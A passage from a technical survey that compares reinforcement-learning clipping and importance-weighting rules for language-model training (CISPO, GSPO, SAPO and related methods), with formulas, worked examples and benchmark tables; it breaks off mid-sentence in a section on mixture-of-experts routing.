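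Some limit on the weight is useful because rare tokens can reach very high ratios. A token that goes from probability 0.001 to 0.03 has a ratio of 30, although its probability rises by only 2.9 percentage points. Such ratios do not always make training unstable, since Jin and colleagues trained without clipping at four updates per batch and lost no accuracy. *UP* (2026), a paper on another alternative to clipping, therefore overstates the problem when it argues that instability is inevitable. The risk should still grow with the number of updates, because ratios can drift further.

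The cap makes the gradient biased. With exact importance weighting, a token's expected share of the gradient is its sampling frequency times its ratio. For the token above, this is $0.001 \times 30 = 0.03$, its current probability. A cap of 5 reduces the share to 0.005, one sixth of the correct value. If the token has a positive advantage, DAPO reduces the share to zero, so CISPO's bias is smaller in this case.

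A more serious drawback is that CISPO keeps updating a token even after its probability has changed a lot. Suppose a token in a correct response goes from probability 0.1 to 0.6 within one batch. The direct effect of another update on its logit is proportional to the weight times $(1-\pi)$. That product was 0.9 at the start and is now $5 \times 0.4 = 2.0$, so the effect has more than doubled, whereas DAPO would have stopped updating the token. The effect fades only as the token's probability approaches 1. For a token in a wrong response whose probability is falling, the weight shrinks along with the ratio but never reaches zero.

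CISPO does not guarantee that entropy will stay within a reasonable range, although MiniMax says that the rule keeps it there. CISPO removes both clips, which usually have opposite effects on entropy, but the covariance between probability and advantage remains and can still drive entropy down.

### The comparison on Qwen2.5-32B

To test the rule outside the hybrid model, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional base model, on the *DAPO* mathematics problems with GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO or DAPO at the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps.

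This comparison is the main evidence for CISPO in the MiniMax-M1 report, but it consists of only one training curve per method on a 30-problem test. Training steps are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a model that writes longer responses uses more computation per step. The result is still informative because the comparison used the model and training problems for which the DAPO team had developed its recipe.

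Other researchers have since adopted the rule. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses CISPO and cites ScaleRL, a large comparison of training recipes, as the reason.

### Numerical precision in the M1 run

The full reinforcement learning run for M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost about $534,700 to rent. For the run to succeed, MiniMax had to fix a training–inference mismatch that kept rewards from rising.

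MiniMax compared the generation and training software layer by layer and found that most of the error came from the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. Values there were very large, so rounding errors were large too. After MiniMax switched that layer to 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities rose from about 0.9 to 0.99 and stayed stable through training, and rewards began to increase. Smaller conventional models had not shown the problem. ScaleRL later measured the effect of the same fix on accuracy.

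Even with a correlation of 0.99, there can be sizeable errors on rare tokens. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the other gives 0.015, the difference hardly affects the correlation, but their ratio is 1.5. If the denominator of the importance ratio came from the generation software, this mismatch could clip the token under DAPO's bounds before any update, while CISPO would keep the token but give it the wrong weight.

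MiniMax also had to change the optimizer's settings. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero. The default constant in MiniMax's comparison was $10^{-8}$, but most of M1's gradients were smaller than $10^{-14}$. For a steady gradient of $10^{-14}$, the default constant shrinks the step to about a millionth of its intended size. MiniMax used $10^{-15}$, which keeps the step at about 91% of its intended size. It also shortened the period over which AdamW averages past gradient sizes, because gradients in successive updates were only weakly correlated.

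### Garbled text at longer lengths

MiniMax first trained M1 with responses limited to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit in five stages to 80,000. Late in each stage, some responses became incoherent toward the end. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns text a lower probability, rose at the same time.

MiniMax blamed an imbalance between right and wrong responses. Wrong responses grew longer much faster and reached the length limit first, so negative advantages dominated the late parts of the text. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right and have 30,000 tokens each, while the 12 wrong ones have 60,000 each. The advantages sum to zero across responses, but the token-level loss counts each response's advantage once per token. The wrong responses then carry twice the total weight of the right ones, and every token after the 30,000th has a negative advantage.

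A negative update moves probability from the sampled token to alternatives that may make no sense. Late in a long response, there may be no correct examples to raise the probability of a sensible alternative. *DAPO* adopted the token-level loss partly to discourage gibberish in long responses, but the same weighting seems to have contributed to gibberish in M1.

MiniMax made three changes:

- It stopped generation when 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.
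- It combined a response-level loss with token-level normalization to reduce the imbalance between right and wrong responses.
- It lowered both the limit on the overall gradient size and CISPO's cap on the importance weight.

It also reduced the share of synthetic logic problems, whose responses often became repetitive and harmed long-context training.

The lower cap does not directly address the cause that MiniMax identified. A token that earlier updates made less probable has a ratio below 1, so the cap does not affect it. Lowering the cap limits the weight of tokens whose probability has risen, including those that gained probability when updates suppressed others. MiniMax does not report what each change contributed, so the cap may have mattered less than the other fixes.

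### Collapses traced to wrong responses

In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that CISPO can collapse when its bounds are too tight for wrong responses. Their method, DISPO, uses separate bounds for right and wrong responses, so they could adjust the weights independently in each of four cases.

Two of these cases produced sudden failures. When the researchers capped the weight at 1 for tokens in wrong responses that had become more probable, the model began to repeat itself and its responses grew very long. A probable token already has a small gradient, and the cap reduces it further. If such a token's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.9, its weight is normally 3 and the gradient on its logit is proportional to $3 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.3$. With the cap, this falls to 0.1, which may be too small to undo the increase.

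The other failure came from a lower bound of 1 on the weights of tokens that appeared in wrong responses and had become less probable. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.002 normally has a weight of 0.2. The bound raises this to 1, which makes the update that lowers the token's probability five times as strong. Response length then fell towards zero.

For correct responses, the effects were more gradual. Letting weights rise above 1 increased entropy and sped up learning, but accuracy eventually declined. An upper bound of 1.28 gave a higher peak accuracy than a bound of 11, because entropy rose more slowly. Letting weights fall below 1 reduced entropy and brought a smaller gain. Allowing both worked better than allowing either alone.

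The researchers then compared complete methods on three base models, with 16 updates per batch. The third model in the table is a mixture of experts. The overall score is the plain average of five mathematics benchmarks, each with 16 tries per problem:

| Model | Measure | DAPO | CISPO | DISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | 38.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| | Overall (%) | 56.6 | 57.9 | 60.2 |
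| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | 50.2 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| | Overall (%) | 62.8 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | 45.8 | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| | Overall (%) | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63.7 |

CISPO had a higher average score than DAPO with all three models, which supports MiniMax's result, even though CISPO's entropy fell throughout training and DAPO's rose. However, the scores come from the checkpoint with the highest AIME 2024 accuracy in each run, which inflates the AIME 2024 scores for every method and leaves out any later decline.

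DISPO's advantage over CISPO came from its treatment of correct responses. Karaman and colleagues ran CISPO with bounds of 0 and 101, which amounts to almost no clipping, and used the same bounds for wrong responses in DISPO. The two methods differed only on correct responses, where DISPO's bounds were 0.8 and 11. Ratios above 11 should be rare, so much of the gain probably came from the lower bound of 0.8, which gives more weight to tokens in correct solutions that other updates have made less probable. That fits the entropy curves, which rose under DISPO and fell under CISPO.

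It is unclear how high CISPO's cap must be. Karaman and colleagues report that CISPO collapsed in their setup with any cap below 101, but later link the repetition failure to caps below 2. MiniMax lowered its cap to make training more stable, and ScaleRL found that the cap had little effect on CISPO's performance. The evidence that CISPO fails with a cap of 1 is convincing, but the need for a cap near 100 may be specific to Karaman and colleagues' setup.

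Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, saw a different kind of collapse when they trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B as an agent, a model that acts over many turns. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, CISPO improved faster than GRPO at first but collapsed around step 130. Gradients exploded, and the model stopped writing its actions in the required format. CISPO's final success rate was 54.4%, compared with 62.4% for GRPO. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the rates were 26.0% for CISPO and 83.9% for GRPO.

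The researchers looked for the cause in SAPO, a similar method that also keeps gradients outside the usual range. During its collapse, the number of tokens with extreme ratios grew rapidly, and most of them came from wrong responses that had become less probable. Leaving such responses out of the update raised CISPO's success rate on ALFWorld to 78.9%. A stronger penalty for distance from the reference model lowered it to 38.5%, and larger mini-batches to 21.6%.

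In effect, this fix restores the lower clip but applies it to whole responses. As in Karaman and colleagues' second failure and MiniMax's account of the garbled text, training became unstable when the optimizer kept lowering the probability of text that it had already made less likely. CISPO's shrinking weight weakens these updates, but may not weaken them enough when there are many long wrong responses.

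### CE-GPPO's bounded gradients

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CE-GPPO*, also restore the gradients that clipping removes, but let a developer control each side separately. The method is an earlier one from the group behind the entropy-ratio test, and the ACL conference published it in July 2026. The weight on each token's gradient is

$$w_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \beta_1(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } r_{i,t} < 1-\varepsilon \text{ and } A_i < 0 \\ \beta_2(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } r_{i,t} > 1+\varepsilon \text{ and } A_i > 0 \\ r_{i,t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

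With both coefficients at zero, this is PPO. Most tokens outside the clipping range are rare, so $\beta_2$ controls how much probability rare tokens in good responses can gain, which raises entropy. $\beta_1$ controls how much the optimizer keeps suppressing rare tokens in bad responses, which lowers entropy. The aim is to avoid both entropy collapse and a continuing rise in entropy, which the researchers call entropy explosion.

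They trained two distilled reasoning models, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and eight responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| GRPO | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 54.9 | 65.3 |
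| CE-GPPO, $\beta_1 = 0.75$, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 54.1 | 67.5 |

Changing the coefficients moved entropy as predicted. With $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the 1.5B model's entropy fell quickly, and accuracy dropped once entropy was very low. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the 7B model's entropy rose early in training without a clear gain in accuracy. In another run with those coefficients, the researchers raised $\beta_1$ to 0.5 at step 585, after which entropy stopped rising and accuracy improved further. The best setting differed between the two models, so the method still needs some tuning.

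The same study tested CISPO on the 1.5B model and reported a collapse, with accuracy and entropy falling sharply late in training. CISPO averaged 47.6%, below GRPO. Su and colleagues conclude that limiting gradient size is not enough when every token keeps its gradient.

That result says little about MiniMax's version, because the researchers used bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 on the importance weight. MiniMax used no lower bound. The table compares the weights under several versions, with a cap of 5 for MiniMax's as before and $\beta_1 = 0.75$, $\beta_2 = 1$ for CE-GPPO:

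| Advantage | Ratio | CISPO, cap of 5 | CISPO, bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 | DISPO | CE-GPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Negative | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |

In a PPO-style rule, a tighter lower bound protects rare tokens in wrong responses by removing their gradients sooner, but in CISPO it does the opposite, because it keeps the weight from shrinking. If a token's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, a lower bound of 0.8 makes its weight eight times as large as it would otherwise be. The optimizer then keeps suppressing rare tokens, which would lower entropy. The low upper bound also weakens the correction for tokens in wrong responses that have become more probable. Both effects resemble the failures in Karaman and colleagues' experiments. *ARLArena*'s formula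 for CISPO also has a lower bound, which may have contributed to the collapse there if it was close to 1.

### CISPO in the MiniMax-M2 series

MiniMax kept CISPO for its next family of models. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the company's training system, calls it the core algorithm for M2.5, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from May, gives the details. The importance weight is now

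$$\hat r_{i,t} = \operatorname{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\ 0,\ 1+\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{high}}\big)$$

The ratio cannot be negative, so the lower bound of 0 has no effect. The rule is the same as in M1, but this notation makes it explicit that the ratio is not clipped from below.

The advantage has changed more. M2 models work as agents over as many as 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions, so one score for the whole attempt says little about any single step. MiniMax adds smaller rewards and penalties along the way, for example for badly formatted tool calls, and rewards faster completion. A token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from its own step onwards, minus a baseline $B_i$:

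$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{p=t}^{T} r_p - B_i$$

Here $r_p$ is the reward at step $p$, not an importance ratio. Suppose a model receives a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted tool call, later receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, and has a baseline of 0.6. Tokens up to and including the faulty call have an advantage of −0.1, while later tokens have +0.4. The advantage can change sign within a response, but CISPO applies the same cap to the importance weights in both parts.

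The M2 models also returned to full softmax attention, because MiniMax found that its hybrid design did worse on complex multi-step reasoning at larger scale. MiniMax evidently considers CISPO useful for conventional models as well, even though the clipping problem that led to it had been worst in the hybrid.

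## One importance ratio per response: GSPO in Qwen3

CISPO keeps every token's gradient, however far the token's ratio has moved. A month after CISPO's release, Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a rule that keeps or drops whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO). It computes one ratio for the entire response instead of one for each token, and Qwen used it to train its Qwen3 models.

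The team wanted to stop training runs from collapsing. With GRPO, large models could suddenly lose their abilities, often permanently. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping bounds, length limit or training problems did not fix the run. The GSPO paper never mentions entropy, and this failure is different from entropy collapse, though both can happen in one run.

### The argument against token ratios

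Importance weighting uses samples from one distribution, $q$, to estimate an average under another, $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[f(z)\,p(z)/q(z)\big]$$

Zheng and colleagues note that this correction relies on many samples. GRPO usually has only one token from each next-token distribution, because long responses rarely share the same preceding text. They conclude that the token's weight cannot correct the distribution and only adds noise. In their account, this noise builds up over a long response, and clipping makes it worse. They also argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. The checker scores whole responses, so the optimizer should weight and clip whole responses too.

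The claim about single samples is too strong. Even one weighted draw gives an estimate that is right on average if $q$ can produce everything that $p$ can. That estimate is noisy, but a batch contains millions of tokens, and their errors partly cancel.

Sampling whole responses does not meet this demand any better. The optimizer may have 16 responses to a prompt instead of one token per position, but the space of possible responses is vastly larger than a vocabulary. A response's true weight is also the product of all its token ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance $\delta$, the product over $T$ tokens has variance $(1+\delta)^T - 1$. For $\delta = 0.001$ and 10,000 tokens, that is about 22,000. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by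 dividing the number of samples by one plus this variance, so a batch of 8,192 responses would have an effective size of less than one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also warns that a few samples with huge weights can dominate the average in long agent runs.

Token ratios are flawed because they ignore how much more or less likely the preceding text has become. Zhang and colleagues show that the correct weight for the token at position $t$ is the product of all ratios up to and including $t$, whereas GRPO uses only the last factor. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* equivalently describes token weights as giving an unbiased gradient of a different objective.

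The Qwen team itself later explained when that other objective is good enough. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and use the approximation

$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

When the $\delta_t$ are small enough, the token-level objective has almost the same gradient as the response-level one, so the optimizer can use the token-level objective even though the reward is given to the whole response. For long responses, however, the $\delta_t$ must be very small. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 0.04% more likely, the product of the token ratios is about 55, but the approximation gives 5.

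The principle of matching units is therefore not a requirement. Zheng and colleagues treated it as one at first, but in their December paper they went back to clipping individual tokens and reported that it worked well enough.

### The length-normalized ratio

GSPO avoids the exploding product by taking a root of it. The ratio for response $i$ is the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \big(r_{i,1}\,r_{i,2}\cdots r_{i,|y_i|}\big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

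The logarithm of $s_i$ is the average of the token log-ratios.

The objective applies the usual clip once per response:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

Without clipping, the gradients of the two methods are

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} r_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

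$$\text{GSPO:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

Only the weight on each token differs. On the first update of a batch, when every ratio is 1, the two gradients are identical.

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response becomes ten times more likely and the others do not change. The response's ratio is then $10^{1/1000} \approx 1.0023$. If the response is wrong, GRPO gives that token a weight of 10, whereas GSPO gives all 1,000 tokens a weight of 1.0023. The ordinary clip does not limit GRPO's weight in this case. GSPO thus prevents a single token from dominating the update. If the response is right, GRPO drops only that token from the update, whereas GSPO drops all 1,000 because the Qwen team set the ratio's upper bound at 1.0004.

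The outcome depends on length. The table shows what the same tenfold change does in right responses of different lengths, and how much likelier the whole response can become before its ratio reaches 1.0004:

| Length in tokens | Ratio after one tenfold change | GSPO's decision | Increase in the response's probability at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0023 | drop | 1.5 times |
| 5,000 | 1.00046 | drop | 7.4 times |
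| 10,000 | 1.00023 | keep | 55 times |
| 30,000 | 1.00008 | keep | about 160,000 times |

The normalized ratio is therefore not the true importance weight. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) both point out that GSPO gives the same weight to a short and a long response with the same average log-ratio, although their true weights differ exponentially. GSPO gives up the exact correction in return for much lower variance.

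Within the clipping bounds, $s_i$ differs from 1 by at most 0.04%, so every token that GSPO keeps has nearly the same weight as under plain REINFORCE. GSPO therefore works mainly by removing responses from the update when their average per-token likelihood has already moved too far in the direction that the advantage favors.

### Fewer tokens but faster learning

The main experiment started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, after the team had fine-tuned it on example responses. Both methods made four updates per batch. GSPO's clipping bounds were 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1. GRPO's bounds, which the team had tuned carefully, were 0.2 below and 0.27 above 1. With the same compute and number of problems, GSPO reached higher training reward and did better on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and the programming contest site CodeForces.

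The GRPO run used routing replay to keep changes in expert selection from disturbing its token ratios, and the GSPO run did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the importance ratio. The paper gives the results as training curves, without final scores.

GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, and adjusting the clipping bounds did not change the order of magnitude of this gap. Zheng and colleagues take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. However, the two counts measure different things, because GRPO removes a token when that token's own probability has changed too much, while GSPO removes a whole response, with thousands of tokens whose probabilities may mostly have barely changed.

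Bounds this narrow also make frequent clipping likely. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team, measured how much token log-ratios vary within a response, using more than 100,000 responses from off-policy updates. The variance was typically below 0.02. Even if it were a tenth of that, and the tokens varied independently, the average log-ratio over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.00045, which is more than the distance from 1 to either bound.

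The filter may also treat right and wrong responses unequally. On text sampled from the old model, the expected log-ratio is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how much the old and new next-token distributions differ. Once this divergence exceeds about 0.0003 nats per token on average, a typical response that the optimizer has not yet used will be below the lower bound. GSPO then drops it if it is wrong and keeps it if it is right. Training mostly on right responses tends to lower entropy, as Jin and colleagues found when they removed the negative advantages. GSPO could therefore speed up entropy collapse, but the paper has no entropy curve to show whether it did.

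Other groups' entropy measurements are limited but do not suggest that GSPO is worse than GRPO. Shen and colleagues trained the same base model with both methods. They describe GRPO's main failure as entropy collapse and GSPO's as a growing length bias.

GSPO's accuracy advantage over GRPO varies. Zhang and colleagues trained models to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter over up to five turns. With Qwen3-4B, GSPO averaged 47.7% across four benchmarks and GRPO 43.2%. With Qwen3-14B, the averages were 55.5% and 54.6%, and GSPO was 5.5 points behind on one benchmark. In the agent experiments where CISPO collapsed, Wang and colleagues found that clipping whole responses was a key factor in stable training.

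GSPO may also be less affected by the training–inference mismatch. Most systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software before an update. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the generation software's probabilities directly, because an average over a response is less sensitive to errors on single tokens. But averaging only helps if the errors cancel, and a systematic difference of 0.05% per token would push the ratio past either bound. The paper does not report a test of this suggestion.

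### One decision for thousands of tokens

In exchange for stability, GSPO keeps or clips each response as a whole. Gao and colleagues point out that a few tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot can push a response out of the clipping range, so that the many tokens that have hardly changed contribute nothing to the update. In a long response, the average can instead hide a few extreme tokens, which then stay in the update.

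Like GRPO, GSPO divides each response's gradient by its length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) cancels this division by multiplying each response's loss by its length. The Qwen team's December experiments support such a change, since Zheng and colleagues found that, with one update per batch, dividing by length left training stable but reduced accuracy.

The original paper already offered a more flexible variant, GSPO-token, for agents and other settings where different parts of a response deserve different advantages. It replaces $s_i$ with a token-level quantity

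$$s_{i,t}(\theta) = \operatorname{sg}[s_i(\theta)]\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\operatorname{sg}[\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})]}$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator. The fraction always equals 1, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$, but its gradient goes through the individual token. Each token can then have its own advantage $A_{i,t}$. If all the advantages in a response are equal, the method is the same as GSPO.

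When a response has tokens with both positive and negative advantages, GSPO-token can clip some of them without dropping the whole response. If the response's ratio is above the upper bound, only the tokens with positive advantages lose their gradients. But all tokens still share one ratio, so a single extreme token can affect the rest. The paper reports no experiment with this variant.

### Ratios for parts of a response

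*SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Subsentence-level Policy Optimization, which uses a unit between the token and the response. It splits each response at line breaks and computes a geometric-mean importance ratio for each segment, so an extreme token can remove at most its own segment from the update.

The clipping bounds also depend on the segment's average entropy $\mathcal{H}$. In the version for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the upper bound is $1+\mathcal{H}$, capped at 1.75, and the lower bound is the smaller of $1-\mathcal{H}$ and 0.8. A segment at 0.3 nats therefore has a range from 0.7 to 1.3. If its entropy is close to zero, the upper bound is close to 1, so updates from correct responses stop almost as soon as the segment becomes more likely. GSPO has no such direct measure against entropy collapse.

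The researchers trained two mathematics models on about 8,500 problems and averaged the scores on five benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 46.2 | 55.5 |
| GSPO | 44.4 | 53.8 |
| SSPO | 46.7 | 56.0 |

Segment ratios alone raised the smaller model's average from GSPO's 44.4% to 45.5%, and the entropy-based bounds added the rest of the gain. The differences are small for a test in which each model gave one answer per problem and the researchers reported the best score from checks every ten steps. Solving one more AIME problem adds 0.67 points to the average, which is more than SSPO's lead over Clip-Cov at either model size.

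Yang and colleagues also found that GSPO clipped almost nothing, whereas the Qwen team had seen it clip far more than GRPO. Yang and colleagues used responses of at most 3,000 tokens, so a tenfold increase in one token's probability would be enough to exceed the Qwen team's upper bound. Much wider bounds would explain the difference, and a GSPO baseline that rarely clips is not a good test of the method.

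*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) divides each response into segments based on the model's uncertainty. It smooths the entropy along the response and places boundaries at high peaks, where the model may be choosing between approaches. Each segment has its own importance ratio and receives a share of the response's advantage, with larger shares for segments of higher entropy. HISPO splits each share equally among the segment's tokens. If two segments have equal entropy but one has 100 tokens and the other 400, each token in the shorter segment therefore gets four times as much of the advantage.

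On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, HISPO averaged 28.5% over eight tries on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.1% for GSPO, 26.8% for GRPO and 25.6% for DAPO. Its pass@8 was 42.5%, against 40.6% for GSPO. When the researchers sampled new answers from the same HISPO and GSPO checkpoints, HISPO's lead in average accuracy shrank to 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +2.0. The interval for pass@8 also included zero. HISPO's responses grew longer than the others' during training, which makes the model more expensive to use. All runs trained small LoRA matrices on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about models as large as those Qwen designed GSPO for.

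Zhang and colleagues propose CTPO, which uses a cumulative ratio that is more faithful to importance sampling. It weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. This product varies more as the text gets longer, so CTPO widens its clipping range with the square root of the token's position. CTPO averaged 51.4% with Qwen3-4B and 58.8% with Qwen3-14B, more than three points above GSPO at both sizes.

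Most of the gain on the larger model came from the widening range. With fixed bounds, CTPO scored 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO's 55.5%. The proof that the cumulative ratio is unbiased assumes that the advantage depends only on the text so far. In the experiments, each token's advantage was based on the final answer, which also depends on later tokens, so the proof does not cover the algorithm the researchers ran.

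### Soft gates in place of hard clipping

Other methods reduce a token's weight gradually as its ratio moves away from 1. SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization), which the Qwen team published four months after GSPO, multiplies the ordinary gradient weight $r$ by

$$4p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma\big(\tau(r-1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A larger temperature $\tau$ makes the weight fade faster. Gao and colleagues used 1.0 for right responses and 1.05 for wrong ones. Updates from wrong responses move probability to many unsuitable tokens, so the researchers wanted them to fade sooner. With 0.95 for wrong responses, training was clearly less stable.

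The team tested SAPO on another fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, again with four updates per batch. SAPO trained stably for longer and reached higher accuracy than either GSPO or GRPO with routing replay, both of which collapsed early. Qwen then used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text.

Gao and colleagues show that SAPO behaves like a soft version of GSPO when the ratios within a response are similar and close to 1, but the resemblance is mostly formal. At a response ratio of 1.0004, where GSPO drops a correct response, SAPO's gate reduces the response's weight by less than one part in ten million. SAPO limits the influence of individual tokens whose probabilities have changed severalfold, but it has almost no effect on responses with the small average changes that GSPO filters out.

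Soft Sequence Policy Optimization, which unfortunately shares the abbreviation SSPO with the subsentence method, combines a soft gate for each token with a geometric mean over the response. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, give each token the weight

$$w(r) = \frac{1}{1+(\log r/\tau)^2}$$

and multiply it by the geometric mean of all the gated ratios, which is usually close to 1. The table compares this token weight at $\tau = 0.5$ with SAPO's full weight at $\tau = 1$:

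| Ratio | SAPO | Soft Sequence Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

SAPO's gate reduces the ordinary weight by at most about 23% for tokens that have become less likely (ratios below 1), so the optimizer can keep suppressing tokens from wrong responses. This is consistent with the collapse that Wang and colleagues traced to such tokens.

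Glazyrina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with responses of up to 512 tokens. Their method scored 91.6% on GSM8K, 66.6% on MATH-500 and 20.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.5%, 64.2% and 10.0% for GRPO. SAPO scored 82.8%, 58.6% and 10.0%, but the paper lists a lower SAPO temperature for wrong responses than for right ones, the reverse of what SAPO's designers recommend. In their own method, Glazyrina and colleagues chose a larger $\tau$ for wrong responses to make those updates fade faster, but in their formula a larger $\tau$ makes them fade more slowly.

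The measured experiment did not include GSPO. A second table in the paper lists GSPO scores on three larger models, but the limitations section describes that comparison as a "calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings". Those scores and the accompanying entropy curves are therefore not evidence about how GSPO performs.

Shen and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Their own method, VESPO, applies a soft gate to the true response ratio $W$, without length normalization. The weight is

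$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$ for right responses and the two values exchanged for wrong ones. A right response that has become twice as likely has a weight of 0.20, and one that has become five times as likely has practically none. At GSPO's upper bound, a 10,000-token response could be 55 times as likely and still have its full weight.

The researchers varied the number of updates per batch and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

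| Updates per batch | GRPO (%) | GSPO (%) | SAPO (%) | VESPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

GSPO scored higher than GRPO with up to 16 updates but slightly lower with 32 and 64. SAPO beat both with four updates but failed badly with 32 or more. The Qwen team's successful SAPO runs used two or four updates, so that success may not carry over to older data. CISPO, which the researchers tested only with eight updates, collapsed around step 280 and scored 48.7%. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect late failures, including the four-update GSPO run's collapse near step 1,200.

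To test length normalization, Shen and colleagues added it to VESPO. Dividing by the full length, as GSPO does, made training collapse around step 350, and dividing by the square root of the length caused repeated gradient spikes. They argue that normalization lets long responses dominate the update, which encourages still longer ones. But VESPO's gate is designed for ratios that vary widely, and normalization brings nearly all of them close to 1, where the gate suppresses almost nothing. GSPO's much narrower bounds still filter responses when ratios are this close to 1, so the collapse may come from combining normalization with VESPO's gate.

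## Expert routing as a source of instability in mixture-of-experts models

The Qwen team designed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models, in which a token's probability can change sharply after an update because the router sends the token to different experts. This distorts the token's importance ratio even if the model learned nothing about that token from the update.

### How a changed route alters a token's ratio

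In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives every expert a score $z_e$ based on the token's internal state $h$, and keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores. If $S$ is that set and $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, the layer's output is

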